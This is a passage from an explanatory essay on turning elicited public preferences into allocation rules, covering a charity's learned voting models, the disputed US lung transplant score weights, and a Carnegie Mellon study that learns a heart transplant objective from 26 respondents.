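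There is no agreed standard for who must be included. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of participatory projects, found that they lack a shared set of principles. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that contributing parts of an AI system gives people a legitimate claim over how it is used. That would help the volunteers and donors, but not clients whom nobody asked to contribute.

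It is also unclear whether a vote by someone's model counts as that person's consent. The case for consent is strongest for the 15 voters who examined their models and chose between them. The other eight, including four of the six donors, dropped out before that stage because their schedules or jobs changed, but their models still voted in the simulation. They had agreed to answer questions for a study, which is not the same as authorising a model to vote for them on every future donation.

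Even a carefully checked model goes out of date. One volunteer at first favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, then decided while writing her rule that size should not matter. She could retrain her model because the study was still running. Lee and colleagues considered an open system in which people could join or update their models at any time. The charity would need rules on who could join, when to retire the model of someone who had left, and whether the old division of votes should apply to new members.

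## Lung transplant scores in the United States

The weights that help decide who gets each donor lung in the United States are in regular use, unlike the learned votes in Pittsburgh. They are part of a formula called the Composite Allocation Score (CAS), which has ranked lung transplant candidates for each donor organ since 9 March 2023, the date given in Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect*. The weights came partly from a 2020 survey by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national organ allocation rules. The survey asked patients and professionals how much each consideration should matter, and the OPTN's Lung Committee, made up mostly of transplant specialists, treated their answers as one input among several. In November 2025 the OPTN's board changed the weights against the committee's advice, and the change was still in dispute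 a year later.

### Eight minutes of comparisons

The old rules sorted candidates into strict classes, for example by whether their hospital was inside or outside a circle around the donor's. They also used a lung allocation score that weighted urgency twice as heavily as expected survival after the transplant. The OPTN wanted to replace the classes with a single points score, so that a very sick patient just outside the circle would no longer automatically lose to a healthier one just inside it.

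The OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) to get the public's view of the weights. Participants saw two considerations at a time and rated how much more one mattered than the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The AHP derives weights from these ratings. Alcorn (2020) reports the results in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*.

Suppose a participant says that priority for children matters twice as much as urgency, that urgency matters three times as much as short journeys for the organ, and that children matter six times as much as short journeys. These answers agree with one another and give weights in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. If she had said 4 instead of 6, no set of weights would fit all three answers. A common remedy is to multiply each consideration's ratings against all three, including itself, and take the cube root:

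Children: ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2.00

Urgency: ∛(1/2 × 1 × 3) = 1.14

Short journeys: ∛(1/4 × 1/3 × 1) = 0.44

Dividing each result by their total gives 56%, 32% and 12%.

The Lung Committee had already chosen the six considerations: urgency, survival after the transplant, biology that makes a patient hard to match, age under 18, having once been a living donor, and "placement efficiency", which mostly means being close to the donor. The biological factors are blood type, height and antibodies that would attack many donors' organs. Participants in the exercise saw only these considerations, whereas those in the kidney studies saw descriptions of patients. Staff had considered asking about detailed scenarios but thought that scenarios worked less well when the participants were patients.

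The exercise had 196 participants between August and early October 2020. Of these, 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. People who finished in one session took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per comparison. According to the OPTN (2020) summary of the committee's meeting on 15 October, a committee member in the Washington, D.C., area had encouraged patients there to take part, so many of the patients came from that area. Two thirds of the patient group had received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for one or had a relative who was.

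Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and advised members to read participants' comments alongside the ratings. Staff said that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That is reasonable if the answers are evidence for a committee to consider, but it would be a poor basis for saying that the public had chosen the weights.

### Three sets of weights

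The OPTN compared the community's answers with the Lung Committee's answers and with the old policy. The old policy had no single set of weights, so the research firm RTI International estimated them from past rankings of candidates. The table adds the official weights adopted later, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. All figures are percentages, and some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

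| Consideration | Old policy, estimated | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | CAS from 2023 | CAS from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Prior living donor | – | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

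The committee's 19% for biology corrects the 10% in Alcorn's table, which makes the column add up to only 91%. Alcorn writes elsewhere that the committee gave 54% to considerations of equity, and subtracting the shares for children and living donors from that leaves 19% for biology.

The 81% weight for placement efficiency exaggerates how much distance mattered in practice. Alcorn explains that it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than a lung could feasibly travel. The weight depends on the range of distances compared. If each mile subtracted the same number of points, counting only the first 1,000 miles would reduce the weight to about 49%. Distance was still the largest factor in the old policy over realistic ranges.

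The community column also depends on how the answers are combined. It gives equal weight to six groups: hospital professionals, patients, staff of the organisations that recover organs, laboratory specialists, other professionals and the general public. Each of the roughly eight laboratory specialists therefore counted about eleven times as much as each of the roughly 86 hospital professionals. Weighting every respondent equally would have given more influence to the hospital professionals, the only group that ranked urgency first. Alcorn published both versions.

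The general public gave 36% of the weight to urgency and 64% to survival after the transplant, almost the reverse of the old score's 67% and 33%. Only about ten people, 5% of participants, were in that group, so the pattern across groups is better evidence. Every participant group wanted to give survival more weight than the old score did. Hospital professionals came closest to the old balance, with 56% for urgency and 44% for survival. In its own answers, the committee gave urgency more weight than the old score did, at about 75%, and survival about 25%.

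Part of the disagreement may have come from the question, which defined survival as living at least a year after the transplant. Many participants' comments discussed longer periods, but committee members said they had thought only about the first year and would have answered differently about long-term survival.

### How the committee used the answers

At its next meeting, on 21 October, the committee worked out how the weights would affect real patients (OPTN, 2020). Staff converted the weights into exchange rates between survival time and distance. Under the old policy, one day less to live without a transplant counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The community's answers implied about 27 miles, and the committee's own answers implied 47. One member found the distance figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included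 numbers. The other participants had not seen such figures either.

Another member reported that some patients felt they were "playing God". Staff reassured the committee that it did not have to use the results as weights.

Members then argued about each pair of considerations and took informal polls. Giving children priority beat urgency by 13 votes to 1, with 1 vote for treating the two considerations equally. Some members favoured the young on the "fair innings" argument. Others doubted that a 17-year-old should go ahead of a 19-year-old who was close to death. Ten of 15 votes favoured dropping the priority for living donors, since donating a kidney does not cause someone to need a lung. The final score kept that priority at 5%.

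The committee's chair, Erika Lease, pointed out that nearly everybody survives the first year, so one-year survival hardly separates candidates. The CAS instead uses expected survival over five years. The change probably made the score more useful, but it means a quarter of the points go to a measure the 2020 questions did not ask about.

Federal officials had made several states remove long-term survival from their ventilator rules. Unlike a transplanted lung, a ventilator can go to another patient when the first no longer needs it. Registry staff told the committee that age was the strongest single predictor of survival after a transplant, so using five-year survival to allocate lungs still raises some of the same concerns.

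After these debates, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, simulated the effects of possible scores. Researchers also used optimisation to search for better ones. In the AHP, people state how much they value each consideration, and their answers determine the weights. With optimisation, designers can start from the results they want, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list without much more travel, and have a computer search for weights that are predicted to produce them. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that this search made the weights more design features than statements of values.

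Designers still had to make value judgments about which predicted outcomes counted and how much travel was worth one fewer death. But the final 25% weight for urgency does not measure the share of importance that the public gave to urgency.

The 2020 answers had some influence on the final score. Lease noted that no group supported the old balance between urgency and survival. The final score weights the two equally, which is close to the community's answers and far from the committee's. Placement efficiency got 10%, matching the community's results. Children and living donors together got 25%, less than the 33% the community gave them.

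### Who had authority

Congress created the framework with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which requires the OPTN to consider children's particular needs. A federal regulation, the Final Rule, sets the goals an allocation policy must serve. Within these limits, the Lung Committee chose the considerations and proposed the score. Survey participants and later public commenters could only advise, and the researchers and the registry supplied estimates. The OPTN's board adopted the score in December 2021. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, oversees the OPTN and can direct it to act.

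This is a fairly clear example of a public body using elicited weights as evidence, but once the board had adopted the formula, the formula ranked the candidates. For each donor, a candidate gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each consideration. The computer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results, and the candidate with the highest total comes first. A review board can approve exceptions for individual candidates.

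*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the research so far, reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the weights rather than from other changes in transplant care.

### Lungs that skipped the list

The ranking determines who is offered lungs only if local organ procurement organisations follow it. These organisations recover lungs from donors and normally offer them to hospitals in the order of the list, but they sometimes skip patients, usually to place an organ before it becomes unusable. In October 2025, HRSA published preliminary figures showing that this had become more common after the new lung score began. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

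HRSA suspected that the score had made the process too complicated. Because distance mattered less, the hospitals near the top of each list were more scattered. The number of transplant centres on each list had risen by 50%, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of the board's meeting on 7 November. Each centre has an hour to answer the first notice of an offer, and then half an hour for each potential recipient. One committee member calculated that working through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours.

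The same member noted that this would be true wherever the centres were, so moving them closer together would not fix the underlying problem. Others argued that some out-of-sequence offers are needed to avoid wasting lungs.

At a mid-October meeting, the committee proposed a different plan, changing the points for blood type to help groups that wait longer and giving its earlier efficiency measures time to work (OPTN, 2025). The board had already approved those measures, but the OPTN had not yet put them into effect. The board instead asked the committee to submit a policy proposal by 20 November.

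### The committee's vote and the board's

The committee considered simulations of three new distance scales with different weights on 17 November. The option the board later chose raised the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and made the points fall more steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting, this would shorten the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduce the median number of centres among the first 25 places on a list from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly in the simulation, but within the margin of error.

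Averages could hide harm to smaller groups. Short patients already had lower transplant rates, which might fall slightly further according to the simulations. A registry representative pointed out that most of the people affected are women and that those with blood type O are at a greater disadvantage. All three options slightly reduced transplants for children.

Members also questioned whether the change was still needed, since out-of-sequence offers had been falling for two months without any change to the score. Nobody could tell them whether being skipped made a patient more likely to die, which they needed to know to compare the risks of acting and waiting.

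HRSA's representative replied that skipping the list was itself a serious harm. Across all organs, it had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list and, in the previous year, one organ in five. The representative argued that allocation should be orderly rather than arbitrary, and that rule-breaking exposed the OPTN to lawsuits that took money away from patients. Compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and much less in the West. HRSA expected usable data within about two months of a change, and an attendee said the OPTN could then withdraw or adjust the change.

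That reassurance was weaker than it sounded. A registry representative warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a small increase to show up quickly. Longer waits may also leave patients much sicker by the time of their transplant, which a count of deaths would miss.

All 12 members who voted recommended no change while the OPTN monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the 15% option and three abstained.

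On 20 November the board adopted it by 30 votes to 2. The OPTN (2025) summary of that meeting describes the fall in out-of-sequence offers, to near the level before the new score, as "encouraging". Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once organisations no longer felt watched. This concern was a fair reason not to rely on two good months, but also a reason to continue monitoring.

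The board used an emergency procedure that let it act before asking for public comment. Its resolution required a comment period within six months and set the change to expire after twelve months unless the board adopted it permanently. The OPTN (2026) summary of a February executive committee meeting describes the vote as a response to an HRSA directive.

The board rejected the committee's main recommendation on whether to act but followed its fallback advice on which option to choose, so critics who say that it ignored its experts are only partly right. The board also gave more weight to the consideration that both the committee and the community had ranked last in 2020. That alone does not make the decision wrong, since the participants in 2020 could not have known that organisations would skip the list more often.

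### What five percentage points can do

The change took effect on 7 May 2026. All the other weights fell in proportion, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. Their total dropped from 90 points to 85, so each weight shrank by about 5.6%.

Suppose Candidate A has 40 of the 90 points for everything except placement efficiency, but is far from the donor and has a placement rating of 0.3. Candidate B has only 33 of the 90 points but is much closer, with a rating of 0.9. With the distance ratings held fixed, the scores are:

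Old weights:

A: 40 + 10 × 0.3 = 43.0

B: 33 + 10 × 0.9 = 42.0

New weights:

A: 40 × 85/90 + 15 × 0.3 = 42.3

B: 33 × 85/90 + 15 × 0.9 = 44.7

A would have received the first offer under the old weights, but B receives it under the new ones, although neither patient's health has changed. A used to need a lead of more than 6 points on the other considerations to overcome B's advantage in distance, and now needs more than 9.5 of the same points. Distance now counts for about 59% more relative to everything else, because its weight rose while the others fell.

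The real change could hurt A more because the board also adopted the steeper distance scale, which can lower the rating of a patient several hundred miles away.

### Objections from patients and doctors

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, led the opposition. In a February letter supported by 17 other organisations, it asked when the change would begin, whether the public could comment and why the board had overruled the committee (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). At that point patients knew that their scores would change, but they did not know when.

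The foundation's complaint about consultation is strong. The OPTN took more than five months to put its emergency measure into effect, long enough for the usual comment period. But comments opened only on 20 May, 13 days after the new weights took effect, according to the OPTN (2026) summary of the board's May meeting. They closed on 3 July. For part of that period, a fault on the website hid new comments from readers. A board member noticed on 5 June that none had appeared since 22 May, and officials ordered a repair, according to the OPTN (2026) summary of that day's meeting.

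The Lung Transplant Foundation was less accurate about where the points came from. *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* describes the board as taking points from biological factors such as blood type and height, but the official table shows a proportional cut to every other part of the score. Biology lost 0.83 of the 5 points, while urgency, survival after the transplant, and the combined category for children and living donors each lost 1.39.

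An equal cut can still hurt some patients more than others. A patient with blood type O may need the points for biology to compete for lungs from distant donors, and those points now make up for less distance. The foundation was therefore reasonable to worry about who would lose, even though it described the change misleadingly.

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected to both the evidence and the emergency procedure. The Lung Transplant Foundation quotes the society as saying that a major change needs rigorous evidence that a problem exists and that the remedy works. By then, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the foundation's website, which offered a template that took about a minute to submit. Many people cared enough to object, but their comments added few independent arguments because the wording was repeated.

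Fourteen directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington State wrote a more detailed objection, which the OPTN published with the other comments. One of them, Lease, had chaired the Lung Committee in 2020. They argued that the change conflicted with the Final Rule and would penalise patients for living far from the centre of the country. They also thought better lung preservation was already making distance less of an obstacle. The directors have an interest in the outcome because their programmes stand to lose organs under the new weights, but they also have direct knowledge of the patients affected.

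### A commenter who changed his mind

Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, first objected to the change in May. On 5 June he partly reversed his position because he had come to think the score encouraged hospitals to list extremely sick patients and keep them alive with aggressive treatment until lungs arrived. As these patients moved ahead, others would have to wait until they too became extremely sick. He thought giving more weight to distance might weaken that incentive.

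Sinha accepted that deaths on the waiting list might rise at first. But he thought patients might still live longer from the start of their disease, because more would get a transplant before they became critically ill. He also pointed out that proportional cuts keep the other considerations in the same balance.

His last point is correct, though it does not address the new balance between those considerations and distance. His argument about incentives is plausible but untested. Sinha's main evidence was an apparent rise in the share of patients already in hospital when they received their transplant, which could have other causes. The argument also differs from the justification HRSA and the board gave, which was about travel, logistics and compliance. If the aim is to stop rewarding extreme illness, lowering the weight of urgency would be more direct. Sinha still worried about patients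 with blood type O, who he said wait longer than others despite an earlier correction.

### The CHEST study

The opponents' best evidence came from a modelling study in the medical journal *CHEST*. Maryam Valapour of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues used registry data on 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centres. Valapour had attended the committee's November meeting as a member of the registry's staff.

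The researchers estimated how many compatible donors were available to each centre, allowing for the score's preference for nearby patients. This "distance-adjusted donor availability" was already about 30% lower in the West than in the Midwest before the change, according to RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists. The new rules widened the regional gaps. The West Coast directors, citing the same study, wrote that the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed centres more than doubled.

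In simulated rankings, 23.9% of candidates in the top ten under the old rules fell out of it under the new ones. Candidates with hard-to-match biology, such as blood type O, lost the most priority. This supports the foundation's concern about unequal effects.

Availability also fell in every region, although the change did not reduce the number of donor lungs. The measure discounts distant donors, so it tends to fall everywhere when the discount gets steeper, even if hospitals perform as many transplants as before. Likewise, whenever one patient drops out of the top ten, another moves in. The study shows that the change redistributes access on a large scale and that patients in the West are likely to be worse off, but not how many people will die or whether procurement organisations will follow the new list more closely than the old one.

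Only data from after May 2026 can settle that last question. At the June meeting, a board member asked for a public dashboard showing out-of-sequence offers for each type of organ, so that people could judge the lung change. HRSA already included the data in some reports but was still working on the public version. It had told the committee to expect results in about two months, but patients could not check them themselves.

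### Still temporary in late 2026

No final decision had been made public by late 2026. The agenda for the board's meeting on 20 August had no item on the lung score (OPTN, 2026). The 15% weight therefore remained in force as a temporary measure. If the twelve months run from the day the change took effect, the weight will expire in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

The dispute has also delayed similar scores that committees had been developing for kidneys, pancreases and livers. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with the out-of-sequence offers. Researchers can still design new objectives, as one team has done for heart transplants, but they cannot put them into national use without the OPTN.

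## A heart transplant objective learned from 26 people

The lung survey asked people how much each fact about a patient should count. In October 2026, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina argued that this is the wrong question. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, they instead asked 26 people what results they wanted from the whole American heart transplant system. They averaged the answers into one objective and trained a computer to allocate hearts to maximise it. In a simulation with 2019 data, the current policy reached 0.66 of the best achievable score and the trained policy reached 0.95.

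### Judging results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues think that questions about pairs of patients, or about the importance of each patient characteristic, confuse means with ends. Someone who wants nearby patients to have priority may only want fewer hearts wasted, since a heart lasts less than four hours without blood flow. She can't know how much weight distance would need to achieve that, or how many deaths on the waiting list that weight would cause. The researchers would ask her only about results and use a computer to find the rule that best produces the ones she prefers.

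Johnston and colleagues had also asked about results in their study of critical care beds, but they used the answers only to choose among 25 ready-made policies. The heart study produces weights that can score any policy, including one that nobody has designed yet.

Each question showed two sets of results for the whole system. In one example, Option B gave 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than Option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But each year it meant 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call". The researchers had drawn up the six objectives with clinical experts.

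| Objective | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year after listing | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year of listing | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
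| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Years gained are the extra years a patient would live with a transplant. A patient who would live one year without a new heart and eleven with it gains ten. Hard-to-match patients are those with blood type O or high levels of antibodies against donor tissue.

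### Finding one person's weights

The method assumes that each person has a *linear utility*, a weighted sum like the one in Johnston and colleagues' study. It measures each result by where it falls within its range. The program finds the weights in two phases.

The first phase also resembles theirs, since each answer rules out some weights. Suppose only years of life and waiting-list survival mattered. The program might start by offering a gain of 30% of the range in either one. If the respondent picks years of life, its weight must be above 0.5. Next, the program offers 10% of the range in years of life against 30% in survival, which would be a tie at a weight of 0.75. If she now picks survival, the weight for years of life is between 0.5 and 0.75. With six objectives, the program aims each question at the trade-off that is still most uncertain.

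If 30 questions don't determine the weights, the second phase starts with millions of candidate weightings. The program removes those that conflict with earlier answers, then asks the respondent for more comparisons to rank a small random sample of the rest. It uses that ranking to remove many more without asking about them, and repeats the process until it finds the best match. If people answer consistently, the second phase guarantees a limit on the average number of questions, which the first phase alone doesn't.

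Respondents needed 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). They also answered ten random test questions each, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of those answers, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" responses. Agreement rises to 91.2% if errors don't count when the two options' scores differ by 0.1 or less. That tolerance is generous, because the trained policy later beat the current one by only 0.13.

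The researchers also tested whether language models could predict people's choices better by reading their written explanations. For the 13 people who gave explanations, the linear weights predicted 82.3% of test answers and the best language model setup predicted 79.2%, a difference of about four answers out of 130. Reading the explanations therefore gave these models no advantage over the weights, but this doesn't show that people's values are linear. The researchers also had a practical reason to assume linearity. They prove that if people's preferences can take any form in which more is better, finding the best outcome can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

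### From 26 sets of weights to one policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights, which amounts to maximising the respondents' total utility. They describe this as one of many possible methods. The average hides large disagreements among the respondents. The mean weight for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, but the spread was so wide that at least one respondent must have given them about a third of the total weight or more.

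Averaging people's weights also requires a common scale, and the choice of scale changes the result. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's weights add up to 1, years of life gets 58% of the average. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, it gets 41%. Both scales describe each person's preferences perfectly, so no answer to the questionnaire could show which is right. The researchers define their average on the second scale and mention the first as an alternative.

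To build the policy, they used records from January to March 2019 to compute which allocation would have scored highest if every future donor and patient had been known in advance. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge. For each new heart, the policy adds the network's correction to each patient's predicted years gained and ranks the patient with the highest total first. The table shows the results for adult patients from April to December 2019. The "years only" policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain.

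| Result | Current policy | Years only | Trained policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
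| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the averaged utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The trained policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, which rises by 20%. About nine tenths of its improvement in score comes from years of life.

Those years are predictions from statistical models fitted to transplant records from 1987 to 2022, a period that includes the test months. The simulation used such predictions both to choose patients and to score the results. Choosing patients with the highest predicted gains also tends to select those whose gains the models overestimate, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

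The years-only policy scored 0.92 without using anyone's survey answers. A year earlier, four of the five researchers had already found the current policy "considerably inferior" to that rule (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025, *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*). The survey's smaller contribution was to help hard-to-match patients. Maximising years alone gave them fewer transplants than the current policy does, and the trained policy reversed that.

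### What the 0.66 measures

The figures 0.66 and 0.95 are *competitive ratios*, a policy's score divided by the score of an ideal allocation made with full knowledge of the future. Zilberstein and colleagues treat them as a measure of alignment with human values. But 0.66 only measures how far the current policy falls short of that ideal on the averaged utility of 26 people, not how far it is from what the American public wants or what the law requires.

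The size of the ratio also means little, because it depends on where the scale starts. Comparisons between two options show only how much people value differences. The researchers gave zero points to 5 years of life per heart. If they had given zero points to 0 years and kept the value of each extra year the same, every policy would have gained 0.109 points. The current policy's ratio would then be 0.73, with no change in anyone's preferences. A more reliable measure is the share of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight that a new policy closes. The trained policy closes 84% of it and the years-only policy 77%.

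The stronger argument for the trained policy is that it does better than the current policy on five of the six objectives. If the predictions are right, most people who accept the list of objectives would prefer the trained policy, however they weighted them. An exception would be someone who cared almost entirely about waiting-list survival, which barely differs between the policies, and slightly about distance. So the choice between these two policies depends less on the 26 people's answers than on the predictions and the list of objectives.

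### What the researchers settled before asking

The list of six objectives omits priority for children and for people who had once donated an organ, both of which a larger group considered important. In early 2024 the OPTN ran its own exercise on heart allocation, using the same method of paired ratings as for lungs, and received 702 responses. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, reports that medical urgency got 37.4% of the weight, priority for children 23.7% and priority for past donors 14.1%.

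Leaving out children is understandable in a simulation of adult transplants, but adults and children can compete for the same hearts. In Britain, children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long. After pressure from doctors and families, the national transplant service announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Nothing in the six objectives would have led a program optimising them to make that change.

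Respondents to the OPTN exercise gave about 6% of the weight to good results after a transplant, while years of life gained got 37% in the new study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since years gained also depends on how soon a patient would die without a heart. But the OPTN's heart committee had decided to leave survival after transplant out of its first score, mainly because no model for predicting it had wide support, and the new policy relies most heavily on that kind of prediction.

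None of the objectives concerns disability, so respondents could not see whether a policy that gained more years per heart also gave fewer hearts to disabled people. Adding disabled patients' transplant rate as a seventh objective would let them see this. Counting years also raises the same dispute over life expectancy as the pandemic triage plans did.

The linear form rules out minimum standards. At the average weights, one more year of life per heart offsets a drop of about 14.5 percentage points in the transplant rate for disadvantaged areas, whether that rate starts at 60% or 35%. A respondent who thought that no group's rate should fall below 30% could not make that a condition.

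Asking people only about ends also misses their objections to the means. Someone may want more transplants for people from poor areas and still object to a rule that ranks patients by address. Federal regulations prohibit basing allocation on where a candidate lives, except as far as needed to meet other required goals. Those goals include access to transplants, so such a rule might be defensible, but respondents' approval of the result would not show that it is.

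The respondents were a narrow group. The researchers recruited them through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. None was listed as Black, only one lived in the South, and two lived outside the United States. The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit after about eight questions on average. The published demographics don't record disability or experience of heart disease.

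### The researchers' case

The current policy also rests on judgment, that of the experts who wrote its list of 68 priority tiers. The tiers are based on urgency, blood type and distance, and time on the waiting list decides the order within each tier. They imply trade-offs between deaths, years of life and travel, but nobody had to state them. Zilberstein and colleagues put a number on each trade-off, so critics can see it and object.

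There are other reasons to doubt the current tiers. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* found that the tiers rank patients by urgency only moderately well and underestimate the danger to the sickest. Doctors also often bypass the standard criteria. More than 60% of adults in the most urgent status got there through an exception, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of the heart committee's July meeting.

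The method also gives respondents better information than the lung survey did, because they see deaths, transplants and miles instead of abstract labels. Most of its faults can be fixed. Another team could rerun it with different respondents, add objectives or replace the average, then compare the resulting policies. Zilberstein and colleagues present it as a framework for developing future policies, and a small sample is enough to show that the steps work together, but not to support the description of the resulting policy as "significantly better aligned with human values".

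### A representative and lawful version

A representative version would start with a random sample of the public and add enough transplant candidates, donor families, disabled people and Black Americans to report each group's weights separately. Participants should help choose the objectives before researchers fit the weights. The researchers would also have to find out why nearly half of those who started the questionnaire didn't finish, since one that only people with patience or a lot of education complete will distort any sample. They should publish the policies that result from other scales and ways of combining the answers. If those policies differ much, an accountable body has to choose between them.

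The program should treat legal limits as constraints rather than weighted terms, because a large enough gain elsewhere can always override a weighted term. The designers would need to test the survival predictions separately for disabled and older patients, and check whether the policy ranks these patients lower for reasons the law forbids. Patients would also need an explanation of their rank and a way to challenge it, which are harder to provide when part of the score comes from a neural network than when it comes from a table of points.

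The policy would then need the OPTN's usual committee proposal, public comment and board approval. HRSA's pause on new scores covers hearts too, so even the heart committee's own version has stalled. When members discussed the pause in July 2025, they complained that the decision was abrupt and came with little explanation. They argued that delay hurts heart patients most, because heart patients are more likely to die waiting than candidates for other organs. That September the chair told them to expect the pause to last months, up to roughly a year, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of that meeting.

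## Arguments for and against letting a learned objective decide

The heart transplant researchers present their method as an aid to policymakers. A bolder proposal would let the learned objective itself rank the patients, and no official could reject the weights fitted to respondents' answers. Oregon's commission, the Maryland experts and the OPTN's board all kept the power to change or discard what they had learned from the public. The case for giving up that power is still serious, because each argument for it starts from a real fault in how institutions ration now.

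### The case for letting the score decide

A committee can turn down a patient without anybody, including its own members, knowing how much her age counted. A published score shows how much it counted and lets her check whether changing one fact about herself would have changed the result. But publication also shows people which facts to misreport. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles had lied about themselves to get a better score, and describes research on using later audits to keep applicants honest.

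A formula also gives the same score to any two patients with the same recorded facts, whichever hospital they are in. In *Who decides who goes first?*, Battisti and Mannelli (2025) object to leaving rationing to the doctor at the bedside mainly because it is inconsistent. Doctors who choose their own criteria may follow personal values, biases or momentary emotions, so two doctors can treat the same patient differently when supplies are equally short. A formula prevents this, but it also gives the same score to patients who differ in ways nobody recorded.

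Learning an objective from questionnaires lets far more people contribute than could sit on a committee. Designers normally set the goal of an allocation system themselves and ask participants only what they want for themselves. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, instead build the goal from participants' views. They find that in several realistic settings the gain on the participants' measure of welfare can outweigh the loss on the designer's measure. But this comparison requires accepting the participants' measure as a standard, which is part of what critics of learned objectives dispute.

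The bodies that ration now are often unrepresentative too, as were Oregon's community meetings. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a study of a Canadian programme to manage waiting times, found that the public had no part in the programme's decisions, and nobody could tell whether the public would have recognised the experts' reasons. Even a survey with a mediocre sample might improve on such a process.

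A points table that a legislature writes by hand is as open and consistent as one fitted to survey answers, and easier to read than the neural network in the heart study. Only the arguments about participation and unrepresentative committees favour learning the weights from the public, and they more clearly support asking the public than obeying its answers.

### Authority

*From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on digital health, points out that people can accept a not-guilty verdict after a fair trial even if they believe the defendant committed the crime. But a prediction of what a jury would have decided is not a verdict, even if the prediction is correct.

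Even if a model predicted perfectly how every adult in a state would vote on a ventilator rule, the state would not have voted. In a real vote, people know that they are deciding, can hear the other side and change their minds, and can later remove the politicians who carried out the result. Coyne explains the difference as one between evidence and authority. People's judgments count as evidence because of their content, so better evidence can outweigh them, whereas authority depends on who is judging and can bind those who think the decision mistaken.

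*Design choices* (Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan, 2021) describes how researchers in mechanism design came to overlook this difference. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules, such as those of auctions, that steer people's choices towards a chosen result. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If two firms bid their true values of $10 and $6 for an advertising slot, the first gets it for $6, and neither could have gained by bidding differently. Economists defended such rules partly because they let people act on their own judgment.

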